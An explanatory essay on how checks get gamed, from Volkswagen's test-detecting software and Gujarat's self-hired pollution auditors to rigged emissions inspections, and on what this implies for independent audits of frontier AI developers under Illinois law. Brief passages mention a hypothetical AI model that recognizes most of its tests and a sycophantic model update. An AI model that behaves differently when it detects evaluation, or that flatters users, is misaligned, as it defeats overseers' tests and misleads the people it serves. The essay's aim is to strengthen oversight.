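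The city then let Jacob and Levitt test the method. In 2002, staff from outside the schools retested more than 100 classes. In the classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected, scores fell by more than a grade level on average. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answer patterns kept their gains, so Jacob and Levitt had also been able to clear good teachers with the method.

Cheating increased after Chicago introduced its penalties, but Jacob reports that it explains only an extremely small part of the city's gains. Most of the difference between the two tests must have come from things the rules allowed. The method for detecting cheating also works only if teachers don't know about it, since a teacher who knows can avoid changing the same block of answers on every sheet.

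### Air on days without monitoring

Many particle monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. These checks are announced, like a police patrol whose location drivers know. Satellites pass over every day, so their measurements can help check whether the air is worse on the five days when the monitors are off.

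In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data on airborne particles to compare days when pollution monitors were on with days when they were off. The air around the monitors was about 1.6% more polluted on the off days. At that rate, the monitors would understate average pollution by about 1.3%. The difference was greatest when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The warnings are probably good for people's health on the day, but cities seem to have timed them partly for the monitors.

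The distortion in China was much larger, because local officials could influence the reported figures. The central government later automated the monitors and had them send readings directly to the capital. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, compares readings just before and just after each station switched. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching rise in pollution, so the earlier figures had been too low. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had kept some of them from protecting themselves.

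A satellite measures haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, not just the air people breathe at street level, and it can't measure through clouds. These errors make it a poor basis for issuing fines, but they don't follow a six-day schedule or change on the day a station is automated, so they do little to distort either comparison.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still. During the test, the software switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

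More laboratory tests wouldn't have helped, because the cars did run clean in the laboratory. They were like the hypothetical AI model that recognizes 80% of its tests, but they recognized nearly all of theirs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The group had hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both passed the standard test in a California laboratory. On the road, according to results published in May 2014, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the equipment nor ordinary driving could explain the Volkswagens' excess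 emissions.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators found that emissions on the road were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models, the company admitted using the software. By then it had sold these cars in the United States for about seven years, and around 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

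In 2011 the European Commission's own research center had already reported that diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. The results showed that the laboratory test was failing, though they didn't prove that anyone had cheated, since a manufacturer can design a car around a gentle test without using software that detects it. European regulators did little about the problem until the American case became public.

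### Crimes that the police didn't record

Campbell described how police departments avoided recording complaints, and noted that nobody had an independent record to check them against. England and Wales have had such a record since the early 1980s, in the form of a large government survey that asks people at home whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported.

A January 2013 analysis by the Office for National Statistics found that recorded crime fell by 33% from 2006–07 to 2011–12, while the survey showed a fall of only 17% for comparable offenses. If the survey was right, the share of crimes that the police recorded fell by about a fifth over those five years (67 ÷ 83 is 0.81). People might also have reported fewer crimes, but the statisticians suspected that the police had become less careful about following the recording rules. Regular outside audits of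 crime recording had ended in 2007, at about the time the gap began.

In late 2013 a serving police officer, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were manipulating crime figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label from recorded crime. The figures remained official statistics but were no longer certified as meeting the required standard.

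Inspectors then checked a sample of reports against the police's own records. In November 2014 they estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violent offenses and 26% for sexual offenses. This shows both of Campbell's effects, since the figures understated crime and victims whose cases went unrecorded were less likely to get an investigation or any support. Not all of the under-recording was deliberate, as inspectors also blamed poor training and supervision.

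The survey couldn't have produced these percentages, because it shows that the two trends differ but not which reports went missing. It also excludes murder and thefts from shops, and for many years it left out most fraud. If fraud had risen while burglary fell, both measures could have made crime appear to fall faster than it did.

### What the working checks shared

In each case, someone measured the same thing with an instrument independent of the first. Satellites don't follow the monitors' schedule, a portable analyzer doesn't need rollers, and survey interviewers don't use police files. This independence mattered more than secrecy. Schools knew when NAEP was coming and police forces knew about the survey, but they had little to gain from changing the result and few ways to do it.

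The people being measured also couldn't block publication. Zou didn't need any city's permission to use satellite data, and the West Virginia engineers didn't work for a car company. Kentucky's legislature, not its education department, commissioned the panel that criticized the state's tests in 1995. The panel's report appeared even though the state's education commissioner rejected its finding that the gains were exaggerated (Education Week, 1995). Inspectors paid by the company they inspect lack this independence. Koretz notes that policymakers usually have no incentive to enable studies of score inflation, so these studies are rarer than the tests they examine.

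Publishing a second measurement didn't guarantee a correction. American regulators could refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new models, while the European measurements of 2011 had no comparable effect. These cases also became well known because the check worked, and nobody can list the distorted measures for which no second instrument existed.

### When the second measure acquires stakes

A successful check tends to attract attention, and officials may then attach rewards or penalties to it. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to consider their NAEP results alongside their own tests, partly because of what happened in Kentucky and Texas. NAEP still carries much lower stakes than the state tests. The difference between NAEP and state test results fell from 0.08 standard deviations in the 2003–05 study to about 0.05 in the later study, but the drop doesn't show which test changed,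 and the studies used different states and methods.

Even when a test has low stakes, changes in who takes it can cast doubt on the results. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. Over the same period, the share of students left out because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise. If those extra students would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out would account for about 2 of the 5.9 points. Wise checked the gain by using excluded students' results on the high-stakes state test to estimate how they would have scored on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained statistically significant, although a critic disputed the conclusion.

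Attaching stakes to a measurement does less damage when the people being judged can't tamper with it. In 2004 the British government set itself a target of cutting crime by 15%, measured by the victim survey. Police and ministers could still choose which crimes to concentrate on, and might have neglected those the survey left out, but they couldn't easily change what thousands of households told interviewers.

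Carmakers have more influence over the new European test. Since 2017, new models have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. At first, they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Software has more trouble recognizing the road test because routes and traffic vary. But the rules specify a range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, which gives manufacturers a reason to design for that range. Another measurement is needed to find out how much cars emit outside it, such as roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing traffic.

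China's automatic monitors became a target too, because the central government judged local officials by the readings. In Xi'an, environmental officials got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton gauze into the equipment to filter the air before it was measured. A court sent several of them to prison in 2017.

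## When auditors and inspectors lose their independence

The officials in Xi'an had to get inside a monitoring station to falsify its readings. When a person takes the readings, the party being checked can often get the same result by hiring someone who won't check carefully.

An audit can stop being an independent check in two ways. The auditor may depend on the audited party for pay or future work, and so have a reason to report what that party wants. Or the auditor may be honest but examine mainly records and procedures, and the audited party learns to produce good records whether or not the work behind them is good. Researchers have measured the first problem much better than the second, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

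### Plants that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants that could pollute heavily, because ordinary inspections weren't enforcing the limits. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

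Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) talked to the people involved for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and found that hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants and auditors told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price in their sample was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely looked at them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was ignoring them, and lost.

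To find out how false the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat measurements 59% of plants exceeded it. In 73% of the auditors' reports, the reading fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that contained only 19% of the repeat measurements.

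The repeat measurements did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports, so auditors were making some clean plants look dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

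### Changing who hires and pays

Duflo and colleagues then tested a different system with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
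- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would choose.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at plants in both groups.

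| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

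The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still falsely reported many particle readings as just under the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per liter. The limit is 30, and plants whose wastewater got no further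 treatment elsewhere averaged 191.

Plants seem to have cut their pollution a great deal while still breaking the law. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Accurate audits mainly changed behavior where the regulator was willing to punish the violations they revealed, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%.

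The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of the top 1% reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. In both groups, around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Among the plants that did file, the fall in emissions was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the dirtiest plants under the usual rules were avoiding the audit, which better auditors can't prevent.

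### Which part of the reform worked

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, we can credit the package as a whole with the more accurate reports and lower emissions. We can't tell how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

The parts probably depended on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee and no supervision can simply pocket the difference. Repeat measurements give a weak incentive if plants still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A rough condition for honest reporting is

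chance of a repeat measurement × loss if caught > gain from a false report

With a 20% chance, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. If a plant secretly offers 5,000 rupees for a clean report, the auditor must expect to lose more than 25,000 if caught. (This assumes that a repeat measurement always exposes a false one. Real emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, and the bonus formula averaged the differences across nine pollutants.)

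There is some evidence for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay began to depend on accuracy. The jump didn't occur at the other plants. This supports the bonus, but the comparison is over time rather than randomized, so something else that changed that January could have caused the jump. The evidence for rechecks is more tentative. Auditors working under the usual rules reported more accurately after the colleges had unexpectedly rechecked one of their plants.

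The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check, though the colleges were outside this market because they certified a more polluting class of plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

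### Inspectors who want the customer back

A fixed fee isn't enough to make an inspector independent if the customer can take future business elsewhere. In New York, private garages carry out compulsory emissions tests. The state sets the fee, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and the garage gets it whether the car passes or fails. But the garage may also hope to repair the car, and repairs can be worth over $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

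Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* to see whether competition made garages more lenient. About 93% of cars passed. After the researchers controlled for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage, the pass rate rose by 0.09 percentage points for each additional garage within 0.2 miles. That is a drop from about 70 failures per 1,000 cars to about 69. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect.

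Garages might cluster in places where people look after their cars, so a correlation like this is weak evidence by itself. The pattern in the details makes cheating a much more likely explanation:

- Pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbors at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles and have no customers to lose.
- The effect appeared in cars from 1996 to 2000, whose test is easier to cheat on, and almost vanished in newer ones.
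- It was about four times as large at garages that had opened within the past year as at established ones.
- It was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

The effect of each competitor is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, New York and Mexico that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. One reason may be that even an isolated garage wants to keep its customers, who can drive a bit further to another garage.

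Emissions tests show the same clustering as the audits in Gujarat. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that the number of cars drops sharply just past the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

One remedy is to stop inspectors from competing for customers. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied vehicle inspections in Chile in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* and found that misreporting starts as soon as an inspection company gets a competitor. Giving each area a single company lowered approval rates and permanently reduced emissions without making the service worse. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to serve an area. The remedy works because drivers can't choose another company, much as the plants in Gujarat had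 to accept the auditor they were given.

### Who pays for ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2011 a US government commission on the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The downgrades alone don't show that the conflict of interest caused the bad ratings. House prices fell much further than most people expected, and an agency without that conflict could have used the same faulty models.

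Comparisons between raters are better evidence about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Competition seems to have made ratings worse here too. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market.

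Clothing brands and other multinational companies also pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a standard that forbids both. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts this case and analyzes nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing firm conducted in 66 countries. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each.

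| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team included both men and women, rather than only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more violation |

These figures come from comparing audits of the same factory, so they don't simply reflect differences between good and bad factories. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing firm's managers said this decision didn't depend on the factory's record. Still, Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors recorded, and nobody repeated the audits to find out how many the auditors had missed.

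Who paid for the factory audits had a much smaller effect than the Gujarat reform, though the two aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that the auditor worked on behalf of a buyer whoever paid, and a supplier who paid usually hadn't picked the auditor. The Gujarat reform also changed much more than who paid the auditors. In the factory audits, training made about as much difference as payment, so an independent auditor who doesn't know how to spot falsified payrolls isn't much use either.

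Repeated audits found fewer violations. A factory's second audit recorded nearly one fewer violation than its first, and its third recorded another 1.3 fewer. The counts can't show whether the factories fixed the problems or learned what to hide.

### When a good reputation pays

Auditors have some reason to be honest even when the audited party pays them, because people may stop believing auditors who lie too often, and a report nobody believes isn't worth buying. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in the ordinary market where plants chose their own auditors. They also suggest that reputation works better in markets with a few large audit firms, which have more to lose.

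Whether an auditor benefits from being accurate or lenient depends on who hires it and who knows its reputation. A reputation for accuracy is valuable if investors choose the auditor, or refuse to buy shares in a company with a bad one. But if a polluting plant chooses its auditor and the regulator ignores the reports, a reputation for leniency is worth more. Having few competitors and a lot to lose doesn't guarantee good audits either. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron.

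Reputation also works slowly because it depends on people finding out that a report was wrong, which is a form of delayed ground truth. Bondholders find out when a borrower defaults, but people downstream of a plant in Gujarat may never learn which auditor signed the report on its water.

### Checking the records and missing the work

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still check the wrong thing. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the rapid spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can't watch everything a hospital or university does, so they check whether it has a system for controlling its own work. The organization responds by making itself easy to audit, writing policies, keeping logs and appointing people to maintain them.

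Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork can stop reflecting the work, so that auditors examine documents produced for them while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit can change the work, because people start to prefer tasks that leave a good record. In either case, a clean audit reassures people without telling them much. When an audited organization fails, people tend to conclude that it needed more auditing. Power's argument resembles Campbell's law, but it concerns procedures rather than numbers.

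He relied mostly on interpretation rather than measurement, but there is some statistical evidence for the second effect. *Distortion by Audit* examines how public bodies in Chile buy goods and services. They can hold a competitive auction, which has many rules, or award a contract directly. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found twice as many infractions. Audited bodies then held fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, existing suppliers won more often, and prices may have risen.

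This can happen even when the auditor is honest. The easiest way for officials to reduce their infractions was to choose the procedure with fewer rules, although the rules existed to encourage competition and openness. An auditor who counted infractions would have seen an improvement, and would have had to check what the public bodies bought, from whom and at what price to see the harm.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund makes them more willing to report bad results, but it doesn't help if the audit covers only procedures. The auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure the pollution itself, so a second team could check their readings by measuring it again.

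### Who will audit AI companies

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop frontier AI models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. From January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later, they must also pay for an annual audit. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states ask developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described commitment.

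The Illinois audit differs from both versions of the Gujarat audit.

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| What the auditor examines | Emissions and equipment | Emissions and equipment | Compliance with the law and internal controls |
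| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, with no explicit right of access for the state |

On the first two questions, Illinois resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. The law does try to limit the damage. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. But a garage in New York also gets the same fee whether it gives a pass or a fail, and the prospect of future business still makes it lenient. An AI auditor who wants the contract again next year has much the same incentive. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so losing one client could cost an auditor a large part of its income.

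The law also requires auditors to have relevant expertise and follow accepted auditing standards. Gujarat also had rules about qualifications, and a limit on consecutive years with the same client, but auditors there invented readings anyway. Their reports changed because of a package of reforms that included having someone repeat their measurements. A second team could repeat part of an AI evaluator's work by running the same tests on a stored copy of the model or rereading a random sample of the same transcripts. A judgment that a company's internal controls are adequate would be harder to recheck.

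Illinois gives auditors better access. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Access seemed to matter a great deal in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective. But what counts as necessary depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor deciding whether a company followed its plan may need meeting minutes and test results more than the training data or the model's parameters.

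Power's argument applies here. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the law each year and assessing the internal controls meant to ensure it. Cooley (2026) sees this as progress, because companies will have to demonstrate that their processes work as intended instead of merely describing them. I agree it's better than self-reporting. But a company can follow every step of its plan and still release a dangerous model if the plan relies on tests that miss the danger. For example, an auditor who checked only that OpenAI had carried out its tests of the flattering GPT-4o update would have found little wrong.

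The developer also writes the plan that the auditor checks it against. A company that promises ten difficult tests before each release has more ways to fail than one that promises to take appropriate measures. AI companies could respond to audits by making vaguer promises, much as the Chilean public bodies avoided the procedure with more rules. The law limits this by listing subjects that the plan must cover, such as cybersecurity and the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but a company can cover a subject without committing to much.

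The public will see less than the auditor does. The law has rules for publishing audit results (LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315*, 2026), but no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer has to keep them for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a prosecutor or court might obtain them after a disaster. That would help establish who knew what, but it wouldn't give the regulator an early warning. In Gujarat, the regulator did receive the full reports, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution once the reports were accurate.

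Employees also often know whether the records match the work. The Illinois law requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. A false record is riskier for a company if the people who helped produce it can report it safely.

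### Invited investigators and voluntary promises

Until the Illinois requirement takes effect, outside examination of frontier developers depends largely on the developers' cooperation. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. An unpaid evaluator can still need a company's goodwill to be invited back, so paying evaluators from another source wouldn't be enough to make them independent.

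In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who is there every week can see decisions before a release and notice things that nobody would think to put in a file. This is an advantage over a yearly review of records, and it could reduce the problem that Power described.

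Embedding evaluators in a company could also make familiarity a bigger problem. In the factory audits, teams with an auditor who had been there before recorded fewer violations, perhaps because familiarity made them friendlier or less observant. Embedded evaluators work and eat lunch with the people they evaluate. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. The Gujarat experiment suggests other protections, such as having an outside body choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to recheck some of their work. The company would also have to give up the power to end a placement because it disliked a report.

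On September 29, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes what its auditor finds can legally abandon the arrangement. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that fails to file its audit can lose its water and electricity, but about three in ten plants still didn't file.
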